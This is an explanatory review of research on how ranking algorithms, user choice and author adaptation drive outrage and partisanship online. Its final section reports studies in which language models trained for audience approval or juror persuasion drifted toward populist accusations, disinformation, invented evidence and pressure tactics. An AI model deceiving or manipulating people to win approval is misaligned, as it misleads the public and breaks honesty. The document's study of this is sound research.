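In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) compared what people saw with what they chose. (This is Ronald Robertson, not the Robertson of the Upworthy study.) *Nature* published the research in 2023. During the 2018 and 2020 election seasons, American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their Google results. The published analysis covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020 (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan*).

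The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then averaged the scores of the news that strong Republicans and strong Democrats saw in their results, clicked on there, and visited anywhere on the web. The table gives the difference between the two groups' averages, as reported in the 2022 version of the paper.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
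|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News people clicked in the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, but the news they chose differed more. The last figure for 2020 is roughly the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Much of the small difference in what people saw came from their age, other characteristics, and search terms. In 2020, about 7% of participants made 90% of the clicks from Google to unreliable news sites, while 25% of participants accounted for 90% of the times such sites appeared in results.

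This is fairly strong evidence that Google wasn't showing partisans very different results. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that the group had looked for strong partisan personalization since 2013 and had never found it. But user choice is easier to see in search than in a feed, because a search engine shows nothing until somebody types a query, while a feed shows items without one.

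The bottom row of the table also reflects more than users' choices. "All news people visited" includes articles they reached through links on Facebook or Twitter, where another ranking system had already decided which links to show them, so some of what looks like free choice in a study of Google may be the influence of a different algorithm.

Like the partisan gap between newspapers, these differences between groups can't reveal a change that affects everyone equally, such as an outraged article at the top of every results page. To detect that, researchers would need to score articles for anger and compare the results with a different ranking of the same articles. Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites for partisanship, so an angry column and a weather report from the same newspaper received the same score.

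### Simulated users

Simulations let researchers change the algorithm for all users at once, which no outside experiment has done, but the researchers have to decide how the simulated users behave.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model to simulate 500 social media users, each with the age, party, religion and interests of a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, they used the model to choose whether one user would write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. The resulting network was sharply divided, and about 92% of follows were between users in the same political camp. A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of the followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers and got slightly more reposts.

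Larooij and Törnberg write that these problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". That isn't quite right for their basic model, which filled half of each user's feed with strangers' posts that had already collected many reposts, a simple form of engagement ranking. Their chronological version is a better test because it showed the newest posts by strangers instead. The most popular user then had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but the political division remained, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. They suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral.

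In this simulation, polarized attention does not require engagement ranking, but the link between partisanship and follower count was already weak in the basic model. The correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the differences in popularity. In one of the five runs, the correlation was 0.01.

The main assumption is that a language model playing a Republican plumber follows and reposts as a Republican plumber would. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general patterns with two other models, but all language models learn from similar text and may share the same stereotypes. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that the way researchers construct such personas drives polarization in these simulations. The simulations could also understate polarization, since simulated users often drift toward agreement where real users would keep arguing, as *From Tokens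 To Agents* (2026) notes. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites research in which group effects vanished or reversed once the simulations followed basic design principles. Larooij and Törnberg call their own findings a starting point, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also urges caution.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, avoided language models and wrote down three assumptions about users instead:

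- People click more on items near the top of a list.
- They prefer news from their own political side.
- People with extreme views are more likely to like or share what they have clicked.

They then checked the three assumptions on 432 Americans, who chose from lists of ten articles about the same event, and all three held. Other things being equal, the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one. Participants at the political extremes said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

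In the model, each click gives an article one point, and a like or share can add as many as 100 more. Articles with more points move up the list. Suppose that 100 moderates click a moderate article and 35 of them like it, while 100 people with extreme views click an extreme article and 50 of them like it. If only clicks count, both articles have 100 points. With the full bonus for likes, the moderate article has 3,600 points and the extreme one has 5,100. The extreme article moves up, and people with milder views on the same side start to click it because it is near the top, even though nobody's taste has changed.

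A test with 1,534 people supported the prediction. Half of the lists ranked articles only by clicks and were the same for everyone. The other half gave weight to likes and shares and ranked articles separately for the left, the center and the right. With the second kind of list, left- and right-leaning people clicked extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often. People in the center showed no significant change.

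The 20% can't be attributed to rewarding engagement alone, because the second kind of list was also personalized. Only the simulations separated the two, and there personalization had the larger effect. Participants also had to click exactly one article per list and only said whether they would like or share it. On a real platform, many people would have scrolled past all ten. People with extreme views may well reward angry articles in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

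### Separating what people see from how they react

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, come closest to splitting exposure and choice in data from a real platform. They used retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In their model, the number of times a user retweets an account in a month is, on average,

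retweets = posts viewed × share of those posts by that account × chance of retweeting each one

The first two terms describe exposure and the third describes the user's reaction. A user who views 200 posts, 10% of them from one newspaper, and retweets a fifth of the newspaper's posts will retweet it four times. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers changed only the second term, so that users saw posts from accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted.

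The chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user per month. It also spread people's attention over more accounts and increased the overlap between different accounts' audiences. Both changes occurred in every simulation when all users got the new feed. The researchers changed the third term to simulate short videos that warn people about manipulation. These videos had almost no effect on how separate the audiences were. Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what people see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond.

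But the two changes weren't equally strong. The warnings affected only posts from untrustworthy sources and had small effects in the original experiments, while the chronological feed changed people's exposure to every account. A fairer comparison would need changes of similar size, and it isn't obvious what would count as similar.

The data contain retweets but not views, so separating the user's role from the algorithm's depends on the formula. Four retweets could also come from a newspaper that fills 20% of the feed and gets a retweet one time in ten. That would suggest the algorithm is promoting the newspaper, while the earlier example suggests a keen reader, yet the retweet count is the same. Pisani and colleagues estimated the missing quantities from the previous month's retweets, using six adjustable parameters. In 54 of 55 months, the model fit the next month's retweets better than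 repeating the previous month's did. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. A good fit to retweets still doesn't prove that the model divides them correctly between exposure and reaction.

The model also assumes that accounts keep posting as before and that users never start retweeting an account they ignored the previous month. This rules out new follows, which gave ranking its lasting effects in the X field experiment. The model includes only people who retweeted at least once in every month of a year, and it leaves out replies, which probably contain much of the anger.

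These assumptions may explain why the two simulations of a chronological feed disagree. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users built their network from nothing and split along party lines with or without ranking. Pisani and colleagues' users started with existing ties and could only redistribute their attention among them. The simulations also use different measures, with one counting follows within a party and the other measuring how much audiences overlap. Neither result reliably predicts what would happen if a real platform switched all its users to a chronological feed.

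### Why there may be no correct percentage

Narayanan thinks users and algorithms jointly produce most patterns of this kind. An invented example shows why their contributions are hard to separate. The numbers are the share of posts in a feed that express outrage.

| Audience | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 10% |
| Outrage-prone | 15% | 30% |

The outrage-prone audience sees more outrage than the neutral audience even in a chronological feed, because it follows angrier accounts. Ranking then doubles the amount, since these people react to outrage and the system learns to show them more. The neutral audience doesn't react to outrage, so ranking doesn't add any to its feed.

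An outrage-prone audience with a ranked feed sees 20 points more outrage than a neutral audience with a chronological one. To divide the 20 points, one could start with the neutral audience and chronological feed and change one thing at a time. Introducing ranking first adds 0 points, and changing the audience then adds 20, which attributes the whole difference to taste. Changing the audience first adds 5 points, and introducing ranking then adds 15, which attributes most of the difference to ranking. The table gives no basis for choosing one order over the other.

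A common solution, the Shapley value, is to average over both orders. It is one of several reasonable rules.

| Rule | Points for ranking | Points for taste | Points for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce ranking first | 0 | 20 | |
| Change the audience first | 15 | 5 | |
| Average both orders | 7.5 | 12.5 | |
| Count the combination separately | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Averaging treats the two causes equally, but no switch on the platform would remove the 7.5 points it attributes to ranking. The answer also depends on the unit. Averaging in points attributes 37.5% of the increase to ranking. If the increase is instead expressed as a tripling, averaging the factors by which each change multiplied outrage attributes about 32% to ranking.

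Statisticians call this an interaction, when the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. The problem of dividing responsibility would disappear if ranking added the same number of points for every audience. But engagement-based ranking works by responding to differences between people, so we should expect an interaction. The problem also arose with the editor and the ranker choosing lead stories for the same 100 readers.

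Because of this interaction, a platform's average effect also depends on who uses it. In this example, ranking adds an average of 3 points if 20% of users are outrage-prone and 9 points if 60% are. Two careful studies of the same algorithm could therefore get very different results just because they recruited different people.

Some apparent disagreements in the research are of this kind. The YouTube experiment kept the recommender but removed the user's choices. In the table, this is like moving from the bottom right to the top right, which lowers outrage by 20 points. Experiments with chronological feeds keep the user's choices but remove the ranking, which is like moving from the bottom right to the bottom left and lowers outrage by 15 points. Two teams could both measure correctly, yet one could report that preferences account for the entire excess and the other that ranking accounts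 for three-quarters of it.

A two-way split also leaves out the platform's other users. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' model, a moderate reader sees more extreme news because other people liked it, not because of the reader's own taste or anything the system invented. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares what TikTok recommended to the researchers' bots with a prediction of what it would have recommended if it had simply followed views, likes, comments and shares. This was to check that the Republican skew in the bots' feeds wasn't just a result of Republican videos getting more engagement. The same comparison for outrage would help to separate the effect of other users' reactions from anything else in the ranking system.

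A question about a specific change, such as how much less outrage users would see next month if the platform switched to a chronological feed, has a definite answer. In the example, that answer is 15 points for the outrage-prone audience. The effect of a change in users' taste is harder to test, because researchers can randomly assign people a feed but not a taste for outrage.

### Cause and blame

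Causal estimates alone can't determine who is to blame, because blame also depends on who could have chosen differently, what they knew, and what they would have had to give up.

In the example, the users' taste and the company's formula are both necessary for the last 15 points of outrage. The company chose the formula, can measure its effects and can change it for everyone in an afternoon. A user may not know that the formula exists, and may have reacted to a post without wanting more like it. Most people would therefore blame the company more, even under a rule that assigns most of the points to taste. But if the app has a clearly labeled chronological option and a user keeps returning to the ranked feed for the fights, that user has much less to complain about, even though the percentages in the table are the same.

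Hosseinmardi argued for users' responsibility in Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, saying that they have considerable agency and "may have viewed the same content, or worse, even without any recommendations". This is a reason to blame YouTube less for what they watched, but it doesn't settle what YouTube should do about it. A platform can't defend supplying harmful content by showing that users would have found it elsewhere. The paper says that its findings don't excuse platforms from reducing the harm. Robertson and colleagues give a similar warning about Google, whose results included some highly partisan and unreliable sites.

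Blame doesn't have to add up to 100%. If a company knows that giving replies more weight in its ranking will fill feeds with accusations and does it anyway, it can be fully to blame for that decision. A person who posts a false accusation to get replies can also be fully to blame. People who reply in anger are a harder case, because their replies can push the post into strangers' feeds, but few of them intend that or know it happens.

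## How publishers and posters adapt to ranking

Experiments that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one don't measure how authors adapt to ranking, because both feeds draw on the same authors' posts. Suppose 10% of the posts on a platform are angry, and ranking raises their share of people's feeds to 15%. If authors notice and make 14% of their posts angry, the chronological feed becomes 14% angry and the ranked one perhaps 20%. An experiment would then find a difference of 6 percentage points, although ranking has raised the angry share of the ranked feed by 10.

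### From one post to the next

Authors learn from the responses to one post before writing the next, and the ranking formula influences those responses by determining how many people see each post. For example, an author might publish a calm post that 1% of viewers like and an angry one that 1.5% like.

| | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Views in chronological feeds | 400 | 400 |
| Likes | 4 | 6 |
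| Views in ranked feeds | 300 | 1,200 |
| Likes | 3 | 18 |

Suppose that in a chronological feed, a calm post gets four likes and an angry one gets six. The author might not notice the difference. With ranking, the angry post gets six times as many likes as the calm one, although readers' tastes haven't changed. The author sees the likes but not the reason for them, and could easily conclude that readers strongly prefer anger.

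The chronological rows also show a small reward for anger, so people could learn to express outrage from one another's approval even without ranking. Estimating how much ranking adds would first require knowing how strongly people respond to approval.

### Learning outrage from likes

William Brady, who later ran the Bluesky experiment, studied this on Twitter with McLoughlin and other colleagues. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), they collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

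The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labeled tweets to detect moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. This report uses a similar definition. The classifier wasn't just detecting negative sentiment, since its results correlated only weakly (0.11) with those of a program that does.

They then checked whether people expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares. A doubling of likes and shares predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. In the invented example, ranking triples the likes on the angry post, which would predict about 3–5% more outrage if the same relationship held. The average effect is small, but it may be larger among newcomers. The longer people had been tweeting, the less they responded to recent approval, perhaps because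 they had already adjusted.

Approval for negative tweets in general had a smaller effect among the political users and no detectable effect among the others. People seem to have been learning to express outrage in particular.

However, nobody assigned the likes at random. A two-day scandal could bring an author many likes on the first day and prompt them to express more outrage on the second, even if they never look at the likes. Brady and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for events on particular days, but a dispute within one person's circle could still produce the same pattern. They also found more outrage among users with ideologically extreme networks, who may have learned it there or may have joined those networks because they were already angry.

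Two experiments with 120 people each avoid these problems. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network, then made 30 choices between posting an outraged or a neutral political tweet, both prewritten. In the first experiment, the outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Among participants whose network had shown mostly outrage, the odds of choosing an outraged tweet first were about five to one, while those with a neutral network tended to choose the neutral tweet first. Both groups then chose outrage more often as they received likes. The neutral group changed faster, presumably because the other group already knew what its network liked.

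In the second experiment, each group earned more likes for the kind of tweet its network had shown. People in the neutral network learned to post neutral tweets somewhat faster than the other group learned to post outraged ones. So approval can also make people calmer if calm posts earn it.

Neither experiment involved a ranking algorithm, which shows that people can work out what a crowd rewards from its approval alone. But the participants had an incentive to collect likes and didn't write the tweets themselves, so the experiments don't show how far people would change their own opinions or style to get approval.

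Ranking can also influence posters before they receive any likes. If most of the posts a newcomer sees are furious, fury seems normal. Readers may also overestimate how angry other posters are. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote their tweets, and asked other people to judge the outrage in the same tweets. The observers consistently thought the posters were more outraged than the posters said they were. A newcomer who tries to match the apparent mood could therefore end up angrier than the people already posting.

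### Facebook's bet on conversation

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed ranking to give priority to posts from friends and family and to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions", as Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Mosseri told publishers that Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach, and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that begged for comments. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as trading some of the time people spent on the site for more "meaningful social interactions".

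Internal documents later revealed a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The company's new point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then applied multipliers based on how close the two people interacting were.

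Under these weights, before any multipliers, a recipe with 300 likes and two long comments scores 360 points. An accusation with 40 likes and 20 long comments scores 640, even if most of the comments attack the author.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, described almost exactly this problem in an email to Facebook in the fall of 2018. One BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The company's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting attention. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His complaint extended beyond outrage to junk science and gross images, which he said also did well.

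European political parties had similar complaints. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers similar things.

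### How much the Facebook cases prove

These case reports have no control group, so they can't show what the same people would have posted under the old formula. They do show that professional publishers and politicians believed the new formula rewarded attacks, and that some said they had changed their posts as a result. The sources also had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and parties that had become more negative could avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

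The Polish case is the only one with much outside data. An analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of a social media analytics company, found that negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before, according to a Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). This supports the claim that the rewards changed.

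The parties' behavior fits less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report didn't name the party that claimed to have shifted to 80% negative, so it may have been a different one. Batorski also examined only official pages, and much of the conflict took place elsewhere. Among smaller parties, the far-right Confederation didn't object to the algorithm because it suited the party's "emotional messages". The left-wing Razem found that mocking an opponent's stupid remark was one of the few ways to reach people outside its own circle.

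Evidence on publishers is mixed too. The Outline followed 20 publishers until April 2018 and found that interactions fell for pages that posted clickbait, fake news or deliberately polarizing content, while most mainstream partisan publishers gained. Peretti's email came months later, so the rewards may have changed by then. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019. The researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but couldn't be sure.

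The incentive to be negative may also be limited to certain publishers. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) examined news posts in six countries and found that negative ones, especially about politics, attracted less engagement than the rest. The study modeled a typical post by a typical outlet, so a few large outlets couldn't determine the result. If it is right, an average newspaper has nothing to gain by becoming gloomier, even if attacks pay for a party or a national website. (Its measure covers negativity of all kinds, so furious posts might still do better than sad ones.)

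A better study of the 2018 change would compare publishers with pages that had less reason to adapt. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) made this comparison for later changes, using the pages of companies and sports leagues such as Walmart and the NFL. News became less visible, but not because outlets posted less of it. Publishers don't necessarily leave a platform when they lose reach, though post counts don't measure tone.

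### What Facebook said and changed

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that those divisions had been growing for decades. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, said the newspaper's series contained deliberate mischaracterizations and attributed false motives to the company. Zuckerberg said that advertisers don't want to appear next to angry content. Stone's point about history is fair, but the parties said only that the formula had changed what they posted, which could be true even if Facebook had little effect on national polarization.

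In the spring of 2020, Facebook changed its ranking formula to reduce the weight on predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, but only for political and health content. An internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing a wider change, says that Zuckerberg was open to testing the wider change but wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced interactions. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

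The "angry" emoji has the clearest history, which Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook counted it as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, then cut its weight to zero in September 2020. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

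The angry emoji did not drive the whole feed, and for most posts the weight on comments probably mattered more. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the extra weight applied to all the new reactions, including "love". In 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the "angry" clicks would be worth about 2 billion points and the "love" clicks 55 billion. Anger mattered much more on particular pages, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as anyone else.

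None of these findings shows whether publishers toned down their content after the ranking weights changed. The head of Confederation's social media team hadn't noticed much impact by October 2021.

### Newsrooms that follow social media

Ranking can also affect people who don't use social media, if journalists choose stories by what is popular there. To test whether journalists do this, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (*Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, 2022) collected about 70% of French-language tweets posted between August 2018 and July 2019, along with the online articles of 200 news outlets. They wrote software to match events on Twitter with events in the news.

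Popular events may get coverage because they are important, so a correlation between tweets and articles doesn't show that tweets cause coverage. Cagé and colleagues used an instrument that combines how central the people tweeting about an event are in the Twitter network with how much other news there is at the time. A story can become popular partly because well-connected people happened to tweet about it at the right moment. An abstract from the Tinbergen Institute (2021) reports that greater popularity on Twitter led to more coverage, and that the effect varied between outlets.

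This is good evidence that newsrooms respond to social media, but it concerns the amount of coverage, not its tone. If outraged tweets become popular more easily, outlets would cover more of the events that outrage people, even if every article were calm.

In *Conflict Reporting in the Digital Age*, Hatte, Madinier and Zhuravskaya (2025) come closer to measuring emotion. They examined how American television networks covered the Israeli-Palestinian conflict when internet outages kept people in the conflict zone from posting. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhuravskaya and colleagues attribute the outages to lightning strikes and technical failures, which are unrelated to what American producers want to broadcast.

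When people in the conflict zone could get online, the networks aired more stories about the conflict. The coverage was more emotional, focused more on civilian suffering, and was more sympathetic to the side with more casualties. It paid less attention to foreign policy and elections. These stories also got more engagement from viewers.

Witnesses' posts therefore changed what television showed, but the reason may have had little to do with ranking. A video of a bombed street gives a producer something to broadcast, whichever feed it came from. A report on wounded children may provoke grief as much as outrage. The networks' coverage also became more alike across the political spectrum, so the posts' influence doesn't resemble the growth of partisan attacks on cable.

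Politicians can also learn from Twitter which insults spread, then reach the cable audience with them almost at once. Marques Pereira found in *Trumping the News* that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC covered Donald Trump's tweets within minutes.

### Circulation, ratings and likes

News outlets adapted to measured audiences long before ranking algorithms. Pulitzer and Hearst copied whatever sold, Fox News producers studied minute-by-minute ratings, and local newspapers adopted some of cable's language where cable had won over their readers. Upworthy's editors tested thousands of headlines. Adapting to an audience can also make the news calmer, as when nineteenth-century papers dropped their party insults while competing for more readers.

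Social media gives audience feedback to more people than newspapers and broadcasting did. Circulation figures and ratings measured the audiences of newspapers and programs, so people outside those businesses had no comparable measure of their own. On social media, anybody who posts can see within minutes how people respond, and can also see the response to rivals' posts. An activist with 200 followers can learn from audience feedback as Hearst did, without a newspaper's costs or legal department.

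Ranking also makes an author's reach depend on a formula, which can change even when the audience doesn't. BuzzFeed had much the same readers in December 2017 as in February 2018, but a comment counted for far more in Facebook's ranking by the later date. A newspaper publisher had to please people enough that they would pay a penny, and somebody who despised the New York *World* could add nothing to its circulation by not buying it. On Facebook, a long comment from somebody who despised BuzzFeed could count as much as 30 likes.

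Angry headlines doubled between 2000 and 2019, as we would expect if publishers were adapting to such rewards, but the increase could have other causes.

### Language models trained to win an audience

With human writers, it is hard to separate adaptation from everything else that changes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a cleaner test, in which language models wrote posts about news articles, campaign statements for real candidates and sales pitches for real products. There was no ranking algorithm, and the audience was 20 simulated people whose descriptions never changed, so only the writer could adapt.

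For each article, candidate or product, the model wrote competing messages. A second language model, simulating each of the 20 people in turn, generated comments on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the first model was also trained to predict the audience's comments. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, this way and tested them on 1,024 new items for each task.

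Training improved the models' results modestly. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and Llama's did so 52.4% of the time. In elections, the figures were 53.0% for Qwen and 54.9% for Llama. A different language model then checked the messages for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage with each problem before and after this training.

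| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

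These problems increased even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Of these problems, populism is the closest to outrage. In one example, an untrained model praised a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions made an accusation, saying the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution.

The most dramatic number in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts also became more popular. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different models or training methods. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9% gain in votes next to Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

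El and Zou repeated everything with an audience described only by age, sex, income and similar traits. Populist rhetoric increased again for both models and both kinds of training, by 14–25% in relative terms. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The increase in accusing, populist rhetoric is therefore the most consistent political finding, but it is small, at two or three extra statements per hundred with the first audience.

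It is less certain that real people would reward the same changes. Human raters preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result, but El and Zou did not test the political statements or the news posts on people. Real readers can also check a fact or remember that a source misled them. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change might come from the training itself rather than the audience's choices.

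*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) controls better for that last problem by training one model on randomly chosen YouTube comments and another on the most-liked comments. The second model's comments scored about three times as high on predicted engagement (7.25 against 2.20). The score is estimated from similarity to existing comments, so it doesn't show that people would have liked the new comments.

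No direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest study is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), in which models argued as prosecutors before a simulated juror in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to count. The models were rewarded almost entirely for moving the juror toward conviction.

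After 100 rounds of training against a skeptical juror, the models invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. They also put more pressure on the juror. Logical arguments were persuasive too, but the models earned the same reward whether they won honestly or dishonestly. As training went on, they became worse at recognizing the claims they had made up, so some of the invention was not deliberate.

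Wei and colleagues measured dishonesty and pressure, not outrage, and used a language model as the juror. Of the remedies they tested, combining instructions about acceptable tactics with a reward penalty for unacceptable ones best balanced persuasion and honesty. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.
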